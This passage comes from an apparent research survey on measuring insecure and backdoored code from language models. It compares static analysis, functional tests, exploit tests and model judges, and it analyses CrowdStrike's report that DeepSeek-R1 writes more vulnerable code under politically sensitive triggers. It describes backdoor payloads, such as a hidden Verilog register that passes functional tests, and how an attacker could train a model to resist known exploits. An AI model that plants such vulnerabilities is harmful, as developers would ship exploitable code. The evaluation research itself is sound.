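| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| Passed the tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Secure and working by consensus | 7.0 | 10.2 | 15.5 |

CodeQL found no vulnerability in 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but only 15.5% met the consensus rule. For SVEN, the two rates were 66.3% and 7.0%. The paper's text gives SafeCoder's rates as 54.6% and 10.2%, but its table lists 54.6% as Bandit's rate and 64.8% as CodeQL's.

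The consensus rates don't quite fit the rule, which requires a program to pass the tests, because all three are higher than the test pass rates. For SVEN and SafeCoder they almost equal GPT-4o's rates, so the researchers probably combined the three security judgements and left out the tests. If so, the share of programs that were both secure and working was lower than the consensus rates, at most 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3% for the three methods.

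Broken code explains only part of the fall. CodeQL flagged 13.1% of SVEN's expected programs. Even if all of these were broken, another 32.9% must have been broken without raising an alert. Removing every broken program would therefore reduce CodeQL's 66.3% to between 20% and 33%. The same calculation gives 28% to 37% for SafeCoder and 38% to 40% for PromSec. The rest of the fall comes from programs that ran but that GPT-4o, Bandit or the tests rejected. Some of those rejections may be false alarms, and under a consensus rule one false alarm excludes a program.

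PromSec's results on altered prompts show the effect of broken code on the security rate more directly. Reversing the security advice in the comments raised the share of programs that did not run from 60.0% to 70.8%, and CodeQL's security rate from 98.5% to 99.4%. Rewriting the comments as a student's questions raised them to 76.0% and 99.6%.

### What counted as not working

Some of the code counted as not working in the re-test had only minor faults. For one task, PromSec had to write a function that creates a private encryption key. It wrote a short script that creates a suitable key and prints it. The script failed the test because it had no function with the required name, which a developer could fix in a minute.

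The tests can also contradict the task description. One task is to write a function that decodes a login token and loads it with `cPickle`, Python's tool for restoring stored objects. A program that follows this description would fail the printed test, which supplies a token in a different format, JSON, and requires an exact sentence in return if someone has altered the token.

The re-test also gives no results for the original models on CodeSecEval, so it cannot show how much of the broken code the three methods caused. On HumanEval, a general programming test, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen solved 14.0% of tasks on its first attempt without SVEN and 11.7% with it. A model this weak would probably have failed many of the CodeSecEval tasks even without SVEN.

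### Security gained by deleting code

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, did compare programs before and after. They used two large sets of Python tasks with functional tests to evaluate the same three methods and CodeGuard+, which steers the model's choice of tokens towards secure code.

Judged by Bandit alone, PromSec made GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs safer on one of these sets, BigCodeBench, where the share without an alert rose from 75.4% to 84.7%. But the share that passed all functional tests fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the share that passed them and had no alerts from any of three analyzers fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

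To find out why, the researchers examined tasks on which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had originally written working code with a vulnerability. Their percentages imply 146 such tasks. With SVEN, the new program raised no alert but failed its tests on 69 of them. In 52 of those 69 cases, SVEN had avoided an alert by removing the code related to the vulnerability. In another six, the output was junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. Among programs from the other methods that raised no alert but failed their tests, the relevant code was missing from 58 of 63 for PromSec, 21 of 31 for CodeGuard+, and 12 of 20 for SafeCoder.

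In one task, the model had to write a function that fills a list of files with random numbers. The original program worked, but an attacker could make it write outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, the model kept only the import lines and the function's declaration. That program passes every security check because it no longer writes any files.

A backdoor defence could reduce the measured attack success rate in the same way. If the defence damages the model so that it stops calling the database, the analyzer will find no SQL injection. The researcher would still need to check whether the model had learned to write safe queries or could no longer write queries at all.

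### How each oracle scores broken code

An analyzer raises no alerts on code that does not parse. Lunghi and colleagues therefore discarded such programs when testing FDSP, a method that rewrites code until the analyzer's alerts disappear. Otherwise, FDSP could have eliminated the alerts by introducing a syntax error. Bandit lists unreadable files separately from its alerts, so researchers can count them.

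In languages such as C, a missing library can also stop a program from compiling. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) attributes compilation failures in generated C and C++ code to empty files, syntax errors, unsupported libraries and incompatible platforms. A library may be missing only from the researcher's computer, and the same vulnerable program could compile on a developer's machine.

Other broken programs parse without errors. For a task about reading data from a web request, PromSec wrote code that wrongly treats the request as a dictionary, so the program stops with an error. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure. The program contains none of the dangerous patterns they look for, so even an analyzer that missed no vulnerabilities would give the same result. Only a functional test can distinguish this program from a secure one that works.

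A text match can count broken code as a success for the attacker. SafeCoder's answer to the login token task, reproduced by Tessa and colleagues, includes these two lines:

```python
decoded_token = base64.b64decode(auth_token).decode('utf-8')
pickled_token = cPickle.loads(decoded_token)
```

Loading an untrusted token with `cPickle` is unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), and a text search for `cPickle.loads(` would find it. But the program's first line converts the token into a text string, and `loads` accepts only bytes. The call therefore raises an error before restoring anything, and an exploit test would record no harm. CodeQL and Bandit raised no alert, while GPT-4o labeled the program vulnerable.

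If a backdoored model had written these lines, the text match would correctly detect the payload, and the exploit test would also be correct in showing that nobody could attack the program as written. But a developer debugging the error might well delete `.decode('utf-8')`, which would make the vulnerability exploitable.

Broken code can also pass exploit tests. On BaxBench, Lunghi and colleagues found that models often changed the required address `0.0.0.0` because Semgrep flagged it. The server then ran but could not be reached from outside its container. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, FDSP reduced the share of applications with a successful exploit from 32.1% to 0.0%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 2.4%. The attacks failed mostly because they could not reach the server.

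A language model used as a judge can wrongly rate broken code as either secure or insecure. In the same study, PromSec raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B programs that the judge rated secure from 47.9% to 68.5%, although only 1.4% of the programs still worked. Easley and Farquhar's judge with two reference answers would probably rate broken code insecure.

### An invented example with 100 triggered outputs

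Suppose a researcher gives a backdoored model 100 prompts with the trigger. Thirty of the outputs do not parse, and the analyzer flags 42 of the other 70. The attack success rate is 42% over all 100 outputs and 60% over the 70 that parse.

The researcher then applies a defence that damages the model. Now 60 outputs do not parse, and the analyzer flags 24 of the other 40. The flagged share of all outputs falls to 24%, but the share among valid outputs is still 60%. The last column of the table shows a defence that removes most of the backdoor without breaking more code.

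| | No defence | Damaging defence | Effective defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Valid and flagged | 42 | 24 | 7 |
| Valid and not flagged | 28 | 16 | 63 |
| Attack success rate, all outputs | 42% | 24% | 7% |
| Attack success rate, valid outputs | 60% | 60% | 10% |

The two rates are connected by a simple formula:

rate over all outputs = share of outputs that are valid × rate among valid outputs.

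Without a defence, the share of outputs that are both valid and vulnerable is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. With the damaging defence, it falls to 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, only because less of the code is valid. With the effective defence, it falls to 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, only because the model writes vulnerable code less often.

The 24% figure applies to a developer who makes one request and gives up if the code does not parse. Many coding tools try again after a syntax error. If attempts are independent and have the same chances, one retry raises the probability of getting a flagged program from 24% to 38.4%. With enough retries it approaches 60%, and a defence that seemed to cut the attack success rate almost in half would offer hardly any protection.

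The rate among valid outputs is based on fewer programs as the model breaks down, so its margin of error grows from about 11 percentage points with 70 valid outputs to 15 with 40. The outputs that still parse may also be unrepresentative. If secure queries need more complicated syntax than vulnerable ones, damage to the model could break the secure programs first, which would raise the rate even if the model attempted the payload no more often.

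Neither rate counts payloads in the invalid code. If a text search also found the payload in 18 of the 30 invalid outputs before the defence and 36 of the 60 afterwards, the payload would have appeared in 60 of 100 outputs both times, which would be good evidence that the backdoor had survived. Without such a search, the number of outputs containing the payload could be from 42 to 72 before the defence and from 24 to 84 after it, even if the analyzer made no errors on the valid code.

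The researcher should also count invalid outputs for prompts without the trigger. If about 60 of 100 of those outputs are also invalid, the defence has damaged the model in general. If hardly any are, the defence mainly disrupts the triggered output. In that case, a developer may be better off, because they see an error instead of getting a working vulnerability.

### Denominators in published studies

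SVEN's original evaluation removed duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, then calculated the security rate from the rest. *SecCoder* (2024) does the same. This keeps invalid code from counting as secure, but code that parses and does nothing can still count as secure.

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, show an example in which a model with SVEN completed a function with only comments. Among unique programs that compiled, SVEN raised the security rate of a CodeGen model from 53.65% to 71.91%. When they counted every sample and required it to pass both the functional tests and the security check, the share that passed rose only from 26.07% to 29.14%.

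Removing duplicates causes a different distortion. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once. After duplicates are removed, half of the remaining programs are secure, although a developer would receive a secure one only 10% of the time. In a backdoor study, the same rule would reduce a measured attack success rate from 90% to 50%. A model that has memorised its payload may well produce such duplicates by repeating it word for word.

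*SEEK* (2026) keeps the broken programs and reports two security rates, one for all outputs and one for working outputs only. The second is an average over tasks, and a task with no working output counts as zero. Counting these tasks as zero is cautious when the rate measures security, because a model gets no credit for a task it cannot do. If a researcher applied the same rule to an attack success rate, a defence that left the model unable to write any working code would get a perfect score of 0%.

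The same reversal affects refusals and empty answers. Tessa and colleagues count them in the total so that they do not inflate the security rate. Counting them in the total for an attack success rate lowers that rate, which makes the defence look better.

A program can also fail a joint test without being vulnerable. Tessa and colleagues label 84.5% of PromSec's programs vulnerable because they did not meet the consensus rule, whereas CodeQL flagged 1.5%. If a backdoored model had written these programs, a researcher could have reported either figure as the attack success rate, but the 84.5% would include programs whose only fault was that they did not work.

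A backdoor study can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the counts behind its rates. For each model, with and without the trigger, and before and after any defence, readers need separate counts of outputs that were missing, that did not parse or compile, that ran but failed the functional tests, that worked but were vulnerable, and that worked and were secure. They can then divide the working vulnerable programs by all requests to judge how often a developer would receive a plausible vulnerable program. They can also compare the vulnerable share of working programs before and after a defence to judge whether it changed the code that the model can still write. If the study has no functional tests, the researchers can at least report the number of invalid outputs and read a sample of the rest to check that the relevant code is still there.

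## Exploit tests compared with static analysis in CASE-Bench

Functional tests are a poor way to find a vulnerable payload in working code, such as the `find_user` function in the first section. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *DUALGAUGE* that vulnerable and secure programs often behave identically on normal inputs and differ only under attack.

Attackers can design backdoors that functional tests miss. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) study backdoored models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The payload adds a hidden register, a small storage element that copies the circuit's input and could leak it through physical side effects. The register doesn't affect the circuit's output, so the design passes every functional test. Poisoning did not lower the models' functional test scores, and some scores rose.

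Exploit tests check for the harm directly. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran both exploit tests and static analysis on 28,984 working programs written by language models. The programs come from CASE-Bench, a set of 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In all 145 tasks, the original vulnerable code passes the functional tests. CASE-Bench contains no backdoored model, so the comparison evaluates the oracles, not the success of an attack.

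### From a missing piece of code to a verdict

Each task starts with the last version of a project before its developers fixed a publicly recorded vulnerability. Yu and colleagues removed the vulnerable part of one file (a median of ten lines) and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning any attack or defence. The model receives this description and the rest of the file, then writes a replacement. In most runs it also receives code from elsewhere in the project, because the study's main aim was to compare ways of choosing that extra code.

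The researchers then insert the replacement and try to build and start the project in a fresh container, an isolated environment that holds the software the project needs. If this works, they run the functional tests, which use an average of 4.6 inputs per task. Some are harmless inputs that pass through the same code as the attack.

Finally, the researchers run the exploit and check for an effect they defined in advance. For memory errors, this can be a report from a sanitizer, a tool that watches for invalid operations while the program runs. For a web application, it can be an action the user has no permission to take. The model's code does not have to resemble the developers' fix, as long as the effect does not occur. If the container itself fails, the researchers repeat the run instead of recording a verdict.

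| Outcome | Build | Functional tests | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbuildable | fails | not run | not run |
| Incorrect | succeeds | at least one fails | not run |
| Correct but exploitable | succeeds | all pass | succeeds |
| Secure | succeeds | all pass | has no effect |

The main experiment produced 49,590 outputs. About 42% were unbuildable or incorrect, 44% were correct but exploitable, and 14% were secure. CASE-Bench classifies broken code separately, so such code cannot be counted as secure, which did happen in the re-test of secure-code methods.

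### Checking the tests

An exploit can fail because the program is secure or because the exploit is badly written. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the tests on four versions of the code for which they already knew the correct results.

| Version of the code | Expected result | Tasks with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable original | works, exploit succeeds | 145 of 145 |
| Developers' fix | works, exploit fails | 145 of 145 |
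| Alternative secure solution | works, exploit fails | 143 of 145 |
| Code that refuses every input | fails the functional tests | 145 of 145 |

A reviewer wrote each alternative solution before seeing the developers' fix, to make sure that the tests would accept a different defence. The functional tests also had to reject code that refuses every input, because such code would resist almost any exploit. In six tasks, the tests accepted this code until the researchers strengthened them, which shows how easily useless code can count as secure.

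CASE-Bench also audited some of the models' programs by trying to exploit them by hand. The manual conclusions matched the automatic verdicts in 95.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.90.

### A GIF image with no width

One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, a JPEG library that includes cjpeg, a program that converts other image formats to JPEG. *CVE-2021-20205* in the US National Vulnerability Database describes a flaw in which a specially made GIF image causes a division by zero. The cjpeg program crashed when it tried to convert a GIF with a declared width of zero.

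The fix by DRC (2021), in *cjpeg*, adds this check in two places, because a GIF file gives one size for the whole canvas and another for the image on it:

```c
if (width == 0 || height == 0)
    ERREXIT(cinfo, JERR_GIF_EMPTY);
```

In the CASE-Bench task, the model has to write the code that reads a GIF's dimensions, and the description does not mention that they might be zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote code that built and passed all the functional tests, since ordinary GIFs have a nonzero width. With four of the methods for choosing extra code, the zero-width image triggered the flaw in every run, so the outcome was correct but exploitable.

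A fifth method searched the project for similar code and found the reader for Targa, another image format. *Check image size when reading targa file* (Bossen, 2015) had already added a check for zero dimensions there. GPT-5.4 copied the check, and its code was secure in every run. Functional tests alone would have given all five methods the same result.

The exploit does not measure how serious the flaw is. A commenter on Red Hat's bug report objected to calling the flaw a denial of service, because cjpeg is mainly a demonstration program and the library was unaffected. The flaw also appeared only in a test release. A benchmark that gives one point per successful exploit counts this crash the same as unauthorized access to a patient's records, which is the subject of another task.

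### Where the two oracles disagree

For the static analysis, Yu and colleagues used CodeQL and Joern, which can both trace how data moves through a program. For each task, they ran only the queries for that task's weakness, and they counted an alert only if its reported path passed through the model's code. This excludes most of the accidental detections that can occur when any alert in a file counts.

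| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis raised an alert | 13,167 | 1,901 | 15,068 |
| Static analysis raised no alert | 8,778 | 5,138 | 13,916 |
| All | 21,945 | 7,039 | 28,984 |

Static analysis and the exploit tests disagree on 10,679 programs (36.8%), with a kappa of only 0.25. If the exploit results are correct, static analysis has a recall of 0.60, a precision of 0.87 and a false alarm rate of 27%. Static analysis flagged 52% of the working programs as vulnerable, but the exploits succeeded against 76%. A tool that flagged every program would have matched the exploit results more often than the analyzers did.

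The precision looks good mainly because so many of the programs were vulnerable. If only 10% were vulnerable, as could easily happen when a backdoored model writes code without the trigger present, precision would fall to about 20%.

Some of the 1,901 disputed alerts may be correct, because a program can have a vulnerability that the exploit test does not trigger. But even if all of them were correct, the analyzers' recall would still be low, because they would have found only 63% of the vulnerable programs.

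Among the missed vulnerabilities were bounds checks that are wrong by one, as in this illustration:

```c
if (i <= length)
    buffer[i] = value;
```

If the buffer has `length` elements, the last valid position is `length - 1`, so this code can write just past the end. An analyzer that looks only for a bounds check will accept the code, but an exploit test that writes to position `length` will expose the error.

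The analyzers did better on the projects' own code than on the models' programs. They missed 17% of the vulnerable originals and flagged 13% of the developers' fixes, while the corresponding rates for the models' programs were 40% and 27%. The difference may be partly due to some tasks contributing many more working programs than others. Still, a backdoor researcher who tests an analyzer only on known examples of the payload could overestimate its recall on the code the model writes.

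The choice of oracle also changed which methods looked best. Yu and colleagues ranked 13 methods for choosing extra code with each oracle. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.56, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. If there were no ties, the two rankings put about 17 of the 78 pairs of methods in opposite orders. Yu and colleagues argue that static analysis favoured methods whose code merely contained defensive patterns.

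The methods had similar results, though, with between 11.5% and 18.1% of their outputs secure in the exploit tests, so small errors can change their ranking. Small errors could also change the ranking of backdoor defences with similar results, but an analyzer with these error rates could still distinguish a defence that removes nearly all of the payloads from one that removes hardly any.

### When a failed exploit proves little

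For 40 of the tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit, for example by encoding the attack input differently. The variants succeeded against 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original exploit.

The GIF task shows how this could happen. Suppose a model writes a program that checks only the canvas size, and the exploit file has a width of zero for both the canvas and the image. The program would reject the file and count as secure. But a file with a normal canvas and a zero-width image would pass the check and could still cause the crash.

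If the variants succeeded at the same rate on all 7,039 resistant programs, about 510 more would count as exploitable, raising the total from 76% to 77% of working programs. This increase is small compared with the 24-point gap between the exploits and static analysis. However, other attackers might find variants that these researchers did not think of, so the share of missed vulnerabilities could be higher than 7.3%.

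von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, therefore treat the share of programs that resist all exploits as an upper bound on security. They built a system in which GPT-5 writes new tests for BaxBench, the collection of web applications whose expert-written exploits Lunghi and colleagues used. The system accepts an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable program and fails against a repaired one. The new exploits lowered the upper bound on the same tasks, so some applications that had seemed secure were not. In a backdoor study, better exploits would likewise tend to raise the measured attack success rate even if the model stayed the same.

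Some vulnerabilities do not show in a program's output. In an example from Patir and colleagues, two programs receive a path to a file they should not read. Both return nothing and exit normally. Only an execution record shows that one rejected the path, while the other tried to open the file and failed for an unrelated reason. Patir and colleagues give such records to a language model, whose verdicts had a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 0.885 against human labels. This makes vulnerabilities that don't affect the output detectable, but it again relies on a judge that can misread the code.

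The Verilog payload is even harder to test for. Its hidden register never changes the circuit's output, so an ordinary simulation cannot expose it with any input. A text search for the register would work better, provided the researcher knows what the attacker planted.

Exploit tests also take a lot of expert labour to build. Ten security experts built CASE-Bench, and rebuilding the old version of a project took several hours. They kept 144 of 236 candidate vulnerabilities (one of which supplied two tasks). They rejected 41 because the old code would not build, 30 because the published exploit did not work, and 21 because the vulnerable code was not in one continuous region. The benchmark is therefore skewed towards vulnerabilities that are easy to reproduce, and the analyzers' recall could differ on the rest.

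Automation can reduce the human time needed to create new tasks. Von Arx and colleagues report that a BaxBench task takes about three hours to write by hand, while one made with their system takes 15 minutes of human checking and costs less than $4 in model fees.

### Exploit tests for single functions

CWEval asks for one function at a time, so it doesn't need to rebuild whole projects. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in Python, JavaScript, C, C++ and Go. Each task includes functional and security tests, and the instructions never ask for secure code. Peng and colleagues report func@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs works, and func-sec@k, the chance that at least one both works and passes the security tests.

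With one attempt, GPT-4o wrote a working program 80.8% of the time and a working, secure program 50.2% of the time, so about 38% of its working programs failed a security test. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark with 32 models, using 100 programs per task from each. For the newest flagship models, the gap between the two rates ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a recent model without a planted backdoor can thus have a substantial baseline rate of insecure code.

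Only the single-attempt results are easy to compare with an attack success rate. The func-sec@50 measure requires only one secure program in 50 attempts, while attack@50, the measure in the TrojanPuzzle study, requires only one vulnerable program. If a model writes 49 exploitable programs and one secure program, both the model and the attacker succeed.

On CWEval, as in the re-test, SafeCoder seems safer mainly because more of its code is broken. With SafeCoder, the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that worked but were insecure fell from 17.0% to 8.0%, but so did the share that worked at all, from 30.8% to 15.4%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell only from 55% to 52%.

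The choice of payload also affects how much a backdoor can raise the rate of insecure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly every model fails the tests for log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker uses line breaks to forge entries in a program's log, so a backdoor with that payload could hardly raise the rate. For faulty checks of digital signatures (CWE-347), 73% of the working Go programs were insecure but only 4% of the working Python programs, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithms. An attack could therefore raise the rate much more in Python.

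Some weaknesses have only one or two tasks in CWEval, so a researcher who plants a single weakness would need to write more tasks for it.

### What a backdoor study would need

A researcher could reuse tests from CASE-Bench or CWEval only for tasks where the model could write the planted weakness. The 65 memory-safety tasks in CASE-Bench, for instance, would not help if the payload is SQL injection. Each suitable task also needs an exploit that works against the attacker's version of the weakness. The researcher can check this before testing the model by adding the payload to a working solution by hand. The exploit should succeed against that solution and fail against a secure version, and both versions should pass the functional tests.

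The researcher would then count the correct but exploitable programs from the backdoored and original models, with and without the trigger, keeping the surrounding code the same. Yu and colleagues found that adding one insecure example from the same project raised the share of correct but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt still included the code needed for a secure solution. If a trigger contains code, a control with similar harmless code would help distinguish the backdoor's effect from ordinary imitation.

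To score FloatDoor with exploit tests instead of CodeQL, Loose and colleagues would need to make each unfinished program runnable, supply any database or web server it requires, and write an ordinary test and an attack. They would still have to generate the code on both kinds of graphics processor. They could then test all the programs on one ordinary computer, so differences between test machines would not affect the results.

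An attacker who knows the exploits could train a model to write code that resists them but remains vulnerable to a variant. Public benchmarks are particularly exposed to this, so a study of a determined attacker would need some exploits that were not available when the model was trained. The study could also run static analysis on the programs that resist the exploits and have a person read the ones the analyzer flags. In CASE-Bench, these were the 1,901 disputed programs, about 7% of the working code.

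## DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words, scored by a language model

Writing an exploit test requires knowing which weakness to expect, which is a problem when a model appears to write worse code in certain contexts but nobody knows of a planted payload. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a case. The US security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reports that the model wrote vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

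The researchers knew of no payload, so they had no fixed pattern to search for. They compared the rate of vulnerable code with and without the sensitive words, using a language model to decide which answers were vulnerable.

### 121 wordings of one instruction

Each test began with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The researchers added a context such as "for a cybersecurity company", a place or group such as "based in Taiwan", both, or neither. These additions are irrelevant to the coding tasks. With 50 tasks, 121 wordings and five repeats, they collected 30,250 answers per model, or 250 per wording. They ran the published model itself, to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app or online service.

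The list of wordings contains 13 named organisations, 12 general contexts and nine places or groups, with "none" counted as an option in the last two categories. Combining every context with every place or group gives 108 wordings, and the named organisations bring the total to 121. Tibet probably appeared in 12 wordings, with 3,000 answers across those 12.

The judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). By its scores, 19% of answers were vulnerable when the instruction had no trigger words, and 27.2% were when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rise of 8.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 43%.

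CrowdStrike also shows a program the model wrote for a financial institution in Tibet. It contains hard-coded secrets, reads user data insecurely, and is not valid PHP. Without the line about Tibet, the model wrote a secure program. One such pair is weak evidence. If the rates for the control system are right, only the Tibet answer would be vulnerable in about 22% of independent pairs, and only the other answer in about 14%. The syntax error also complicates the scoring, and CrowdStrike does not report how many of the answers it counted as vulnerable were invalid code.

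### An 8.2-point gap

Assuming 250 answers for each of the two rates, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375,

or 3.75 percentage points. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors. If CrowdStrike had tested only this wording, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

But it tested 120 wordings besides the plain instruction. Even if none had any effect, one or two would be expected to come out at least 8.2 points above the baseline. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons would require a gap of about 3.5 standard errors.

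Such corrections can change a conclusion. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) described the user to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18 ways that varied nationality, gender and experience. Eight descriptions significantly lowered the share of correct programs compared with a neutral prompt when tested individually, but only one did after correction.

The plain instruction may also be the wrong baseline for the Tibet example, because it doesn't mention an industrial control system. The Washington Post had published figures from CrowdStrike's research two months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, the rate was 22.8% for an industrial control system and 42.1% when the request came from the Islamic State militant group. If these figures come from the same runs, almost half of the 8.2-point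 gap appears without any mention of Tibet.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet and plain instruction | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet and control system alone | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Islamic State and control system alone | 19.3 | about 3.4 |

The last row is based on the assumption that about 98 of the 250 Islamic State answers contained code, because the model refused 61% of those requests. The Islamic State result is the strongest of the three, but it provides little evidence about Chinese politics in particular, because developers in many countries train their models to be wary of terrorist groups.

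Each task was repeated five times, and the strength of the evidence also depends on how the vulnerable answers were spread across tasks, which the published totals don't show. Tibet and the control system together produced about 20 more vulnerable answers than the plain instruction. If these came from 20 different tasks, with one extra vulnerable answer each and no changes in the other direction, the evidence for an effect would be very strong. If they came from just four tasks, with all five answers changing on each, it would be weak, because four tasks would all change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

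*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that would deal with both the many wordings and the repeated tasks. Eren and colleagues tested seven models, not including DeepSeek-R1, on 30.7 million programs, and told the models to adopt identities that included 112 nationalities. To estimate how much the results would vary by chance, they shuffled the identity labels among the answers to each task 1,000 times. Before the shuffling, nationality seemed to affect the form of the code more than gender or occupation did in 12 of 14 comparisons. The shuffling showed that the typical variation between nationalities was no larger than chance would produce. The study did not measure security, but CrowdStrike could shuffle its wordings in the same way and count how often the largest gap reaches 8.2 points.

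CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but it names no statistical test and publishes no combined rates. With 3,000 answers to prompts mentioning Tibet and 3,000 to prompts naming no place or group, the standard error would be about one percentage point, before allowing for repeated tasks, so the company probably has the data to settle much of the question.

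*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), published by the law and national security website Lawfare, raises an objection based on the missing rates. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike may have picked particularly bad results. He points out that the 27% figure applies to one very specific scenario, and assumes that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan settings were lower. CrowdStrike's statement that the risk rises by "up to 50%" also suggests that it chose the Tibet example from the high end of its results. If it did, a repeat measurement would probably find a smaller gap.

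### Refusals and the denominator

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always wrote the code. This difference is far too large to be chance, and a refusal is much easier to recognise than a vulnerability. CrowdStrike quotes a stock sentence that the model refused with, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. The study therefore supports the claim that the model treats Falun Gong differently much more strongly than the claim that it writes insecure code when a request mentions Tibet.

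Counting refusals as secure answers also lowers the vulnerability rate. If the model refuses 45% of requests and 30% of the programs it writes are vulnerable, the rate is 16.5%, below the 19% baseline even though the code is worse.

CrowdStrike does not explain how it counted refusals. For the Islamic State requests, it reports a refusal rate of 61%, which means at most 39% of all responses could contain vulnerable code. The reported vulnerability rate is 42.1%, so the researchers must have excluded refusals if both figures cover the same requests.

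Leaving refusals out can create a different error. If half of the tasks lead to vulnerable code 30% of the time and the other half 8% of the time, the average is 19%. If the model then refuses only the safer half, the rate among its remaining answers rises to 30%, even though it writes code the same way. To avoid this, the researchers could compare only tasks that the model answered under both wordings and give each task equal weight.

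Missing answers may have distorted a comparison in the study by Gupta and colleagues. On a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, all 18 user descriptions seemed to improve correctness, by 4.5 percentage points on average. But the neutral prompt had 275 missing answers out of 1,055, compared with an average of 203 for the others. The published percentages all fit a denominator of 1,055, so missing answers apparently counted as failures. The 72 extra missing answers could account for up to 6.8 points, more than the improvement itself.

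### Errors that depend on the wording

To check the judge, one person scored 85 randomly selected answers. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision and recall, and it falls if either is low.

The judge's 91% accuracy means it made eight errors in 85 answers. An F1 of 0.89 is then possible only if the judge and the human both called 31 to 34 of the same programs vulnerable. So the human called at least 36% of the sample vulnerable, well above the published 19% and 27.2%. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, or the check may have used a lower cut-off on the five-point scale. In either case, the judge's accuracy on the answers behind the published rates could differ.

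The two scores also don't show how many of the judge's eight errors were false alarms and how many were misses. Its false alarm rate was about 15% if all eight were false alarms, and its recall was about 80% if all eight were misses.

Scoring errors can create a gap between two wordings with equally secure code only if the error rate depends on the wording. If 19% of programs were truly vulnerable in both groups, a false alarm rate 10 points higher for the Tibet answers would produce an apparent gap of 8.1 points. A sample of 85 answers is too small to rule this out, because only about eight would mention Tibet even if all 85 came from DeepSeek-R1.

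Language-model judges respond to irrelevant information. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that they gave the same text different scores depending on the file's name. The effect that was consistent across texts was small, but the effects on individual texts were often larger. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of language-model judges for software engineering, treats verdicts that shift with irrelevant cues as a sign of bias.

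CrowdStrike does not say whether its judge saw the instruction with the sensitive words. Hiding the instruction might not keep those words from the judge, because a model can repeat them in its answer. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, 8.6% of Gemini's answers referred to the user's nationality. One of CrowdStrike's examples is a web application called "Uyghurs Unchained".

The researchers could test for this bias by replacing "Tibet" with "Texas" in the finished programs and judging them again. The code would be equally secure, so any consistent change in the scores would come from the judge. A judge with two reference answers, like the one used in the sleeper-agent study, would need the same test.

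### An unsuccessful replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication by gersonkroiz and a collaborator. They tried two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. They found no noticeable difference with either a judge that used a five-point scale or one that answered yes or no to a question about one weakness, such as SQL injection. Static analysis of 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests, also showed no noticeable difference.

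These results are weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than they may seem. With 100 answers per wording, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time. If the static analysis covered 282 answers per wording, a perfect analyzer would detect such a rise about 64% of the time, and an analyzer that found only half of the vulnerable programs would detect it about a third of the time.

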